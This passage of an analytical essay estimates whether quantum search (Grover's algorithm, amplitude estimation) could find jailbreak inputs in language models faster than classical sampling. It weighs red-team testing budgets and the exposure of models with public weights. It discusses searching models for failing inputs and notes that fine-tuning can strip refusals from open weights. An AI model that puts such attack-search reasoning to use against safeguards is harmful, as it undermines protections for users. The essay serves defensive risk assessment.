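Babbush and colleagues asked the same question about quadratic speedups in general, using assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. Their first example is a function that takes only 100 Toffolis, or 17 milliseconds, per query. They assumed an ordinary processor would need one clock cycle for each Toffoli, or 33 nanoseconds in total. Their second example is simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, on a problem with 512 variables. Each step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and seven nanoseconds on the ordinary one.

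The table gives the time a quantum computer would have to run before it overtook the classical search.

| Speedup from classical parallel computing | Function with 100 Toffolis | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| None (one processor core) | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| 1,000-fold | 100 days | 880 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 280 years | 880,000 years |

The answer depends heavily on the classical hardware used for comparison. An error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary processor cores to interpret its error checks. Babbush and colleagues calculated that if 3,000 such cores worked on the search instead, the break-even time in the easiest example would rise from 2.4 hours to about a year.

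A more favourable estimate from the finance industry also depends on comparing the quantum computer with a single classical core. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (Alcazar, Cadarso and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the quantum software company Zapata Computing and the bank BBVA, estimates the time needed to calculate how much a bank might lose if a trading partner defaulted. The estimate is about six days on an error-corrected quantum computer and 43 days on one classical core. Such calculations are easy to divide up, so eight cores would be enough to remove the advantage.

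Babbush and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected quantum computers an advantage without a large improvement in error correction. They were more hopeful about quartic speedups, where the quantum computer needs only the fourth root of the classical number of steps. With a quartic speedup, the simulated annealing example would break even after five hours, even if the classical computation used million-fold parallelism. The BBBV bound rules out such a speedup for black-box search.

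Language models are far larger than either example. If a larger function slows both computers by the same factor, s stays the same, and so does the break-even probability. But each query takes longer, so the quantum computer has to run longer to break even.

### What goes into a slowdown of 10¹³?

In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared quantum and classical computers by how many operations a dollar buys in one second.

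For the quantum computer, they used IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor, which costs $1.60 a second to rent. It runs two million operations a second, which they reduced a hundredfold for error correction, so a dollar buys roughly 10,000 logical operations. Working on several qubits at once raises this to about 100,000. For the classical computer, they used an H100 at $2 to $4 an hour. A dollar rents one for 15 to 30 minutes, or about a thousand of them for one second, and buys about 10¹⁸ operations, which is 10¹³ times as many as on the quantum computer.

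Gundlach and colleagues also break this number into three factors. Quantum gates are about 1,000 times slower than classical operations, error correction contributes another factor of about 100, and the remaining factor of 100 million comes from the number of operations that a dollar's worth of graphics chips can perform in parallel.

With s = 10¹³, the formula gives a break-even of p = 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶. The quantum search would then take about 6 × 10¹² consecutive queries, or 200,000 years at one second each. At Gundlach and colleagues' prices, one classical run of the billion-weight model costs about $0.0000002, so either search would cost about $10¹⁹ at break-even, roughly 100,000 times the world's annual economic output. For a more plausible target, a failure that occurs once in a trillion inputs, blind classical sampling would cost about $200,000 and quantum search about $1.6 trillion.

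The estimate is rough, and it favours the quantum computer in two ways. The rental price is for a small machine without error correction, and one with enough qubits to run a language model would surely cost more. Gundlach and colleagues also treat one quantum gate as equivalent to one classical operation. In the worked example, a coherent query takes 100 times as many Toffolis as the classical run takes operations. Accounting for this would raise s to 10¹⁵ and lower the break-even probability to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. On the other hand, the 2025 rental price of a scarce experimental machine may be a poor guide to what a mass-produced one would cost.

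The next table gives the break-even point for smaller slowdowns, still at one second per query.

| Slowdown s | Quantum search wins when p is below | Queries at break-even | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 6 trillion | 200,000 years |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 billion | 200 years |
| 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 62 million | 2 years |
| 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 620,000 | 7 days |
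| 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6,200 | 1.7 hours |

If error correction added no overhead, s would fall to 10¹¹. If quantum gates were also as fast as classical operations, s would fall to 10⁸, but the search would still take two years to break even. Most of the slowdown comes from the low price of parallel classical computing, which better qubits alone would not change.

Gundlach and colleagues also limit a quantum calculation to one month. At one second per query, that allows about 2.6 million queries, enough to find failures as rare as about p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the slowdown s is above about four million, every search that a quantum computer could finish within the month would be faster on classical hardware.

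### How does this compare with attacks on AES and Bitcoin?

Cryptographers have studied the practical requirements of Grover's algorithm most closely for AES-128. Sarah D. and Peter C. used a circuit for the cipher with 3,428 logical qubits and 86,660 T gates. The search is difficult to run because it needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds in sequence. If the computer fails partway through, the attacker has to start again, because nobody can save a copy of the quantum state as they could save an ordinary program's progress.

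NIST therefore suggests limits on an attack's depth, meaning the number of gates that must run one after another. The lowest limit is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, which NIST equated with what an early quantum computer could run in a year. The next is 2⁶⁴, about what an ordinary computer could run in sequence in ten years. Sarah D. and Peter C. added an intermediate limit of 2⁴⁸, or just under two years at 200 nanoseconds per cycle. To find an AES-128 key within that limit, an attacker would have to divide the search among machines with a combined total of about 4 × 10²⁴ physical qubits. The work required would be close to that of an ordinary search through all the keys.

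Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, reaches the same conclusion with a newer circuit. With gates that take one microsecond, a ten-year attack would need about 140 trillion quantum computers, each with 724 logical qubits. Valsorda also quotes NIST's judgement that "Grover's algorithm will provide little or no advantage in attacking AES".

Bitcoin mining is closer to a search for failing inputs, because many answers are acceptable but they are rare among the candidates. Miners look for a block of data whose hash falls below a target, and at the difficulty of January 2025 about one try in 2⁷⁹ succeeded. Dallaire-Demers and BTQ Technologies Team estimate that quantum miners would need about 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts, while the existing network uses 10 to 15 billion watts. Much of this requirement comes from a deadline that someone searching for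 a jailbreak doesn't have. Someone finds a new block every ten minutes on average, so a quantum miner has to split a long search among an enormous number of machines.

The following comparison counts four T gates for each Toffoli in the language model.

| Search | Chance that one try succeeds | Grover rounds | T gates per round | T gates in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 87,000 | 10²⁴ |
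| Bitcoin block, January 2025 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 610,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Failing input, one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 785 | 8 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The quantum search for a failing input needs about 20 million times fewer gates than the one for an AES key, but it is still impractical because a classical search is so fast. A single H100 could run the billion-weight model a million times in a couple of minutes, whereas nobody can try 2¹²⁸ AES keys on ordinary computers.

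At Bitcoin's lowest difficulty, about one try in four billion succeeds. In the mining study, Dallaire-Demers and BTQ Technologies Team calculate that a quantum computer with 1.6 million physical qubits could find a valid block at this difficulty in about 51,000 rounds and 2.2 hours. An efficient modern mining machine uses 17.5 joules to try a trillion hashes, so it could try four billion with less than a tenth of a joule.

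A search for moderately rare failures would fit within NIST's depth limits. In the fastest design for the billion-weight model, a query is about two million gates deep, so the lowest limit leaves room for 550,000 queries, enough to find a failure that occurs about twice in a trillion inputs. For anything much rarer, the attacker would have to split the search or run it for longer.

### Quantum hardware in late 2026

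Existing machines are far smaller than these sizes. The surface code works only when the physical error rate is below about 1%, and Gundlach and colleagues note that superconducting chips got below that rate only recently. They cite a 2024 result from Google's researchers, who stored one logical qubit. The worked example needs hundreds of millions of logical qubits and has to calculate with them as well as store them.

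The fastest error correction runs at about the speed assumed here. Sarah D. and Peter C. report a cycle time of around one microsecond on Google's Sycamore chip in 2022, compared with about 200 milliseconds on a Honeywell trapped-ion machine in 2021. They say current systems sometimes achieve an error rate of one in 10,000, but that one in a million is out of reach. At the better of these two rates, a grid width of about 25 would be enough for the language-model search, which would reduce the physical qubits per logical qubit from 4,800 to about 1,250.

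Without full error correction, quantum computers can run only short circuits. Catt's amplification test on IBM's Kingston processor no longer worked at about 1,170 two-qubit gates. One coherent query to the billion-weight model needs about 17 billion times that many Toffoli gates.

Breaking public-key cryptography with Shor's algorithm is a much nearer goal. Valsorda cites a 2026 estimate by Babbush and others that a quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic, with about 70 million gates. At ten microseconds per gate, this would take about 12 minutes. At the same speed, 100,000 gates a second, one query to the billion-weight model would take six years. The machine would also have far too few qubits to hold the model's intermediate results. The first quantum computers that threaten encryption will therefore be useless for finding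 jailbreaks this way.

In November 2026, Cesarone and colleagues wrote that even their optimisation circuits were beyond current hardware at practically relevant sizes.

### What would have to improve?

Faster Toffolis would help most, because the break-even time falls with the square of the gate speed. Babbush and colleagues worked this out for a classical opponent with a 1,000-fold parallel speedup:

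| Toffoli speed | Function with 100 Toffolis | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1 day | 8.8 years |
| 100 times faster | 15 minutes | 32 days |
| 1,000 times faster | 9 seconds | 7.7 hours |

A hundredfold improvement would make Toffoli gates about as fast as the easy gates. Babbush and colleagues say they could not then rule out a quadratic advantage for some algorithms. A thousandfold improvement would change their conclusion, but would probably require a breakthrough, because the time it takes to measure a qubit limits how quickly such gates can follow one another.

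The number of qubits could also fall. Newer error-correcting codes store many logical qubits together and need far fewer physical ones for each, though they are harder to build and to compute with. Bharti, Haug and Tanggara (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead*, proved a limit on such savings. Storing K logical qubits for S steps with a total error of at most ε takes an amount of hardware, relative to a perfect machine, that grows in proportion to

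1 + log(S/ε)/K.

For a billion steps and an error of one in 1,000, this expression is about 29 with a single logical qubit and about 1.03 with 1,024, because the overhead is spread across the qubits. Bharti and colleagues place an ordinary Grover search near the point where this overhead starts to matter, since it keeps relatively few qubits coherent for a very long time. A search through a language model has hundreds of millions of logical qubits, so this limit would barely affect it. The present requirement of thousands of physical qubits per logical qubit comes from the surface code, and better codes could greatly reduce it.

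Classical computers are also improving. Gundlach and colleagues note that progress in graphics chips may stall in the 2030s, which would let quantum computers catch up, but other classical technologies, such as optical computing, might take their place. They add that light-based quantum computers could be faster than superconducting ones, though less is known about their drawbacks. On current trends, they do not expect quantum computing to meaningfully affect deep learning for another decade or two.

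Watrous, who wrote the 2025 textbook while working for IBM, is more open to a long-term benefit. Watrous writes that Grover's algorithm may not bring a practical advantage for searching "any time soon", but values it as a general technique that can speed up many other algorithms. Any future advantage for jailbreak searches would appear first where one run of the model is short and failures are extremely rare. For example, a small model that gives a one-token answer needs far fewer qubits and finishes each query much sooner. But classical runs of such a model also take very little compute, so the slowdown s would still have to fall a lot.

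## Could testers use the same speedup, and should budgets change now?

Developers have the weights of their own models, so they could run any quantum search that an attacker could. Unlike an attacker with a surrogate or a stolen copy, they also know the instructions and filters that surround the deployed model. They can build these into the oracle, so the failures they find will also occur in the real system. But an attacker needs only one failing input, while a developer wants to know how common failures are and to remove as many as possible.

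### Measuring the failure rate

A single failing input gives little information about p. Brassard and colleagues designed amplitude estimation to measure p, and it uses the overshooting that complicates Grover's algorithm. The chance of a hit rises and falls as the rounds continue, repeating every π/(2θ) rounds. If one input in a million fails, a cycle takes about 1,570 rounds, and if four in a million fail, about 785. The length of the cycle therefore gives θ, and p is sin²θ.

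The procedure has four steps:

1. Prepare the usual superposition of inputs, and a separate counter in an equal superposition of the numbers from 0 to M − 1.
2. Run as many Grover rounds on the inputs as the counter shows. Each part of the superposition goes through a different number of rounds.
3. The direction of the counter's amplitudes now turns steadily from one number to the next, at a rate proportional to θ. Apply a quantum Fourier transform in reverse to convert this rate into a readable number.
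4. Measure the counter. If the result is y, the estimate of p is sin²(πy/M).

This takes M coherent queries. Brassard and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 81%, the estimate differs from p by no more than

2π√(p(1 − p))/M + π²/M².

To measure the failure probability p to within a relative error ε, the tester therefore needs a number of queries proportional to 1/(ε√p), while classical sampling needs a number proportional to 1/(ε²p). The following calculation applies both formulas to a failure probability of one in a million, at 81% confidence.

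| Relative error | Coherent queries | Classical samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,000 | 6.9 million |
| 10% | 64,000 | 170 million |
| 1% | 630,000 | 17 billion |

Taking the median of five runs raises the confidence to about 95%. Measuring p to within 10% takes about 80 times as many queries as finding one failing input.

A tester with no idea of p can start with a small M and double it until the estimate is nonzero, then use the final M to choose the length of a more precise run. If no input fails, the estimate is always zero.

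The original method needs deep circuits. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) cites several newer versions that leave out the Fourier-based step and need much shallower circuits.

### If both sides have quantum computers

A quantum search that finds nothing also sets an upper limit on p. Catching failures of probability p takes a number of queries proportional to 1/√p, so if T coherent queries find no failure, p is probably below

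c/T².

This is the quantum counterpart of the rule of three. The constant c depends on how the tester divides the queries into runs. The next table gives calculated values for 95% confidence and small p.

| Search | Queries needed | c |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the ideal length for a known p | 0.67/√p | 0.45 |
| Six runs of random length, up to 0.64/√p rounds each | 1.9/√p on average | 3.7 |
| Fixed-point search | 2.2/√p | 4.8 |
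| Amplitude estimation with a result of zero | 2.5/√p | 6.5 |

A single run of fixed length is unsuitable as a test despite its low c. A run designed for one failing input in a million would almost always miss if the true rate were about 5.5 in a million, because it would overshoot. The other three methods work for any p above the limit.

An attacker with q coherent queries succeeds with probability at most about 4q²p. After a clean quantum test, this is at most

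4c(q/T)².

The attacker's chance now depends only on the ratio of q to T. To keep it below δ, the tester needs T = 2q√(c/δ) queries. With a fixed-point search and δ = 1%, that is about 44 queries for each one the attacker can make. The table compares this with the other combinations for an attacker who makes 1,000 queries.

| Tester | Attacker | Formula | Clean queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | 3q/δ | 300,000 |
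| Classical | Quantum | 12q²/δ | 1.2 billion |
| Quantum | Classical | √(cq/δ) | 690 |
| Quantum | Quantum | 2q√(c/δ) | 44,000 |

A quantum tester is also less vulnerable to an attacker with better prompts. If the attacker's prompts cause failures 100 times as often as the tester's, a classical tester needs 100 times as many queries to compensate, while a quantum tester needs only ten times as many.

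However, the fixed-point search has to be one unbroken computation, 44 times as long as the attacker's. The tester can't run it if the attacker's run is already the longest the hardware allows. The tester could instead make 300 separate runs, each as long as the attacker's. If the attacker's chance of success were 1%, each run would also have a 1% chance of finding a failure, and all 300 would miss only 5% of the time. The tester would also need a few shorter runs to catch more common failures. The tester would then make 300 queries for each of the attacker's, the same ratio as when both sides are classical.

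A developer facing a quantum attacker might still prefer classical tests. Against an attacker limited to q coherent queries, at δ = 1%, the classical test needs about 27q times as many queries as the fixed-point search, so it is faster whenever a coherent query takes longer than 27q classical runs. In the fastest design for the billion-weight model, a coherent query takes 200,000 times as long as a classical run on one chip, so classical testing would be faster against an attacker limited to fewer than about 7,300 coherent queries.

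### What researchers have run so far

Andriy Miranskyy's *Using Quantum Computers to Speed Up Dynamic Testing of Software* proposes a similar method for ordinary programs. A quantum computer first estimates how many inputs cause errors, then uses Grover's algorithm to find those inputs. Miranskyy tried the search on a program that takes a two-bit number and a true-or-false value, giving eight possible inputs, two of them with deliberate faults. On a five-qubit IBM computer, the two faulty inputs came up most often in 4,000 runs, though less clearly than in simulations.

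Miranskyy lists several obstacles to using the method on real software. The available tool for converting programs into quantum circuits handled only logical operations on single bits, so Miranskyy had to rewrite even this small program by hand. A program that calls a database or website would need a simulated substitute inside the circuit. So would an AI agent that browses the web. The test would miss any failure that depends on how the real site behaves.

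Another obstacle affects testers more than attackers, who can stop after finding one failing input. Each search returns a failing input at random, so a tester will often find the same one again. Collecting K different failing inputs takes roughly K ln K searches, or about 7,500 if K is 1,000.

In *On the Potential of Quantum Computing in Classical Program Analysis* (2025), Guang, Zanotta and colleagues designed circuits for 22 small programs and checked them on ordinary computers. They cut every variable to three bits to make simulation possible, and replaced parts of the largest circuits with classical calculations. The longest program had 2,833 lines and needed 788 logical qubits and about 71,000 gates. With full 64-bit variables, it would need 1,088 qubits and 14.5 million gates. One coherent query to the billion-weight language model takes over a million times as many gates as that.

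Guang and colleagues also suggest using classical analysis first to reduce the number of inputs the quantum computer has to search. This cut the number to around 10,000 for ten of the programs and below ten for another four. A list that short is easy to search without a quantum computer.

*Technical Report* (2024) applies Grover's algorithm to a three-link computer network to find which of the eight combinations of working and broken links cut off a destination. Abreu, Ali, Miranskyy and colleagues (2026) mainly discuss testing quantum programs in their short review, *Software Testing in the Quantum World*. They say quantum search could help find inputs that trigger faults, but expect near-term methods to be "quantum-assisted rather than fully quantum".

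Work on neural networks has mostly aimed to prove that a classifier is robust. *Quantum Robustness Verification* splits the proof between a quantum computer and an ordinary one, which take turns until their results agree. It doesn't use Grover's algorithm. The networks recognised handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 20 units each. A D-Wave quantum annealer, a machine built for optimisation problems, handled the quantum part for 100 images. For one network, the share of correct solutions fell from 73% to 11% as the permitted change to each pixel grew from 1/255 to 8/255. A test on a 65-qubit IBM computer used a single image, and the two computers' results never agreed.

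*Formal Verification of Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, the Fraunhofer research institute's own account of this work, says current quantum computers are too small and noisy to do such calculations alone. It still calls the problem promising because exact classical methods typically take exponentially longer as networks grow.

In *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) came closest to the developer's task. They used amplitude estimation to measure how often a classifier gives a particular answer when its input changes at random. From this probability, they could calculate how many changes an attacker would need to alter the prediction. One experiment asked whether a handwritten digit was a 4, with random changes to 17 pixels. Another removed neutral words from film reviews.

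In the digit experiment, N quantum queries improved accuracy about as much as N^1.92 classical queries, close to the theoretical N^2. But the quantum method's error was higher at the sizes tested. All the experiments were simulations, and the oracle took the classifier's answers from a prepared list instead of running the classifier. Preparing such a list requires running the model on every input, which the search is meant to avoid. Wollschläger and colleagues also assume that a quantum computer could run the classifier about as fast as an ordinary one, but for a language model, the quantum computer's slower speed removes most or all of the advantage.

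### Three options for current budgets

A cautious developer could use the 12q²/δ formula to start testing for quantum attackers now. The extra tests would also provide some protection against classical attackers, but spending the money on finding better attack prompts would usually be more useful.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes one way to do that. An automated attacker learned by playing against models, and its developers then used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. Robustness improved when they increased the attacker's search effort, its training and the range of safety training environments together. The attacker had less practice with multi-turn conversations and with jailbreaks that break content rules, so classical testing could still fill gaps there.

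A second option is to add a margin only where quantum search would give the attacker an advantage. Suppose an attacker can afford C classical runs, and a coherent query costs s times as much as a classical run. The same money buys C/s coherent queries, which are about as effective as 4(C/s)² classical draws while the chance of success is small. The developer should plan for whichever number is larger, C or 4(C/s)². The quantum number is larger only if

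C > s²/4.

If s is 200,000, quantum search would be the greater threat only if the attacker could afford more than ten billion classical runs. An attacker who could afford a trillion could instead get the equivalent of 100 trillion draws from a quantum computer, so the developer would need a hundredfold margin. But if s is 10¹³, as Gundlach and colleagues' prices imply, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10²⁵ classical runs, which would cost about $5 × 10¹⁸, so the developer would need no margin.

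If a margin is needed, extra random tests are unlikely to provide it. Guarding against even the classical attacker with a trillion runs would require 300 trillion clean tests at δ = 1%. The developer would instead have to forecast rare failures or use safeguards that still work when the model fails.

The third option is to leave budgets unchanged and review them when the hardware improves. The following signs would justify new calculations. The thresholds are rough judgements based on the hardware estimates for a billion-weight model, and they are deliberately early:

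- **Relative cost:** a coherent query costs less than ten million classical runs. Quantum search starts to win within a month-long limit at about four million.
- **Gate speed:** an error-corrected Toffoli gate takes less than a microsecond, compared with the 170 microseconds that Babbush and colleagues assumed.
- **Machine size:** one computer has a million logical qubits. The billion-weight model needs at least 64 million.
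- **Demonstration:** someone runs a complete language model on a superposition of prompts, including uncomputing, even if the model is tiny.

Testers would probably get an earlier warning, because quantum computers should be able to break widely used encryption long before they can search a language model for jailbreaks.

For hosted models, the third option is the most sensible, because the developer can run more tests, add filters or withdraw the model if the hardware improves faster than expected. Current budgets are often too small even for classical attackers, and increasing them does not require a forecast about quantum computers.

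### Models with public weights

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can keep it and search it years later with hardware that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. The developer can release a safer version, but that doesn't change the old copies.

Classical search already creates much of this exposure. Suppose a developer tests a billion-weight model on a billion random inputs and finds no failures. That result supports a failure probability below about three in a billion. If the true rate is at that limit, one H100 running at full speed would find a failing input in about nine hours on average. Quantum search would take about three days with the fastest design, at 20 seconds per query. A future machine that took only one second per query would need four hours, about half the H100's time.

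Quantum search has a larger advantage only when failures are rarer. At one in a trillion, the same H100 would take about three years and the one-second quantum computer about nine days, but 1,000 H100s would need only 28 hours. Classical chips will also improve over the years the copies remain available, so a developer planning far ahead has to allow for more classical tries however quantum hardware develops.

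An attacker with the weights may not need a jailbreak, because training an open model on a modest number of examples can remove its refusals. No red-team budget can prevent this. If a model would be dangerous without its refusals, testing how rarely they fail is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish its weights.

Rare failing inputs matter more when the attacker can only send text to a model that someone else runs. For example, a manufacturer might build an open model into equipment that stays in use for 15 years without updates. An attacker could search a public copy for an input that makes the equipment misbehave. The developer can't foresee all these uses, but whoever deploys the model can limit what it is allowed to do and make sure it can be replaced.

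### Comparison with post-quantum cryptography

Organisations are already replacing encryption that quantum computers can't yet break. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a suitable machine exists, and replacing encryption across a large organisation takes years. Michele Mosca, one of the researchers who developed amplitude estimation, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. If x is the number of years that the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption, it is already too late to protect all of the data when

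x + y > z.

We can also apply the rule to language models. For a hosted model, x is the time it stays in service and y is the time needed to run more tests or add safeguards. Both are usually short, perhaps a few years for x and a few months for y. Gundlach and colleagues don't expect quantum computing to meaningfully affect deep learning for another decade or two, so there is time to wait. For an open model in long-lived equipment, x could be 15 years or more, and the sum could exceed z.

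The best argument for acting early is that a developer can't protect a copy of an open model after someone has saved it, just as a sender can't protect a message after someone has recorded it. Forecasts of quantum hardware may also be wrong, and a developer who waits for clear evidence will have already published some models.

However, organisations are replacing public-key encryption because of Shor's algorithm, which gives a far larger speedup than Grover's. A quantum search for jailbreaks would use Grover's algorithm, as would the attack on AES-128 that Valsorda and NIST consider little practical threat. People attacking language models also often have faster classical methods, which people attacking a well-designed cipher rarely have.

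Organisations can respond to Shor's algorithm by switching to new encryption that resists it, at a moderate cost, but developers can respond to Grover's only by making failures rarer, roughly one in a trillion instead of one in a million. No current training method can guarantee such a reduction, and current tests could not confirm it.

Some early steps take little effort. Developers can save the test prompts, random seeds and judge for each model so they can repeat or extend a test later. They can report the upper limit on p and the distribution it applies to, instead of only a success rate. Before publishing weights, they can set q according to the computing power an attacker might have for as long as the model is in use.
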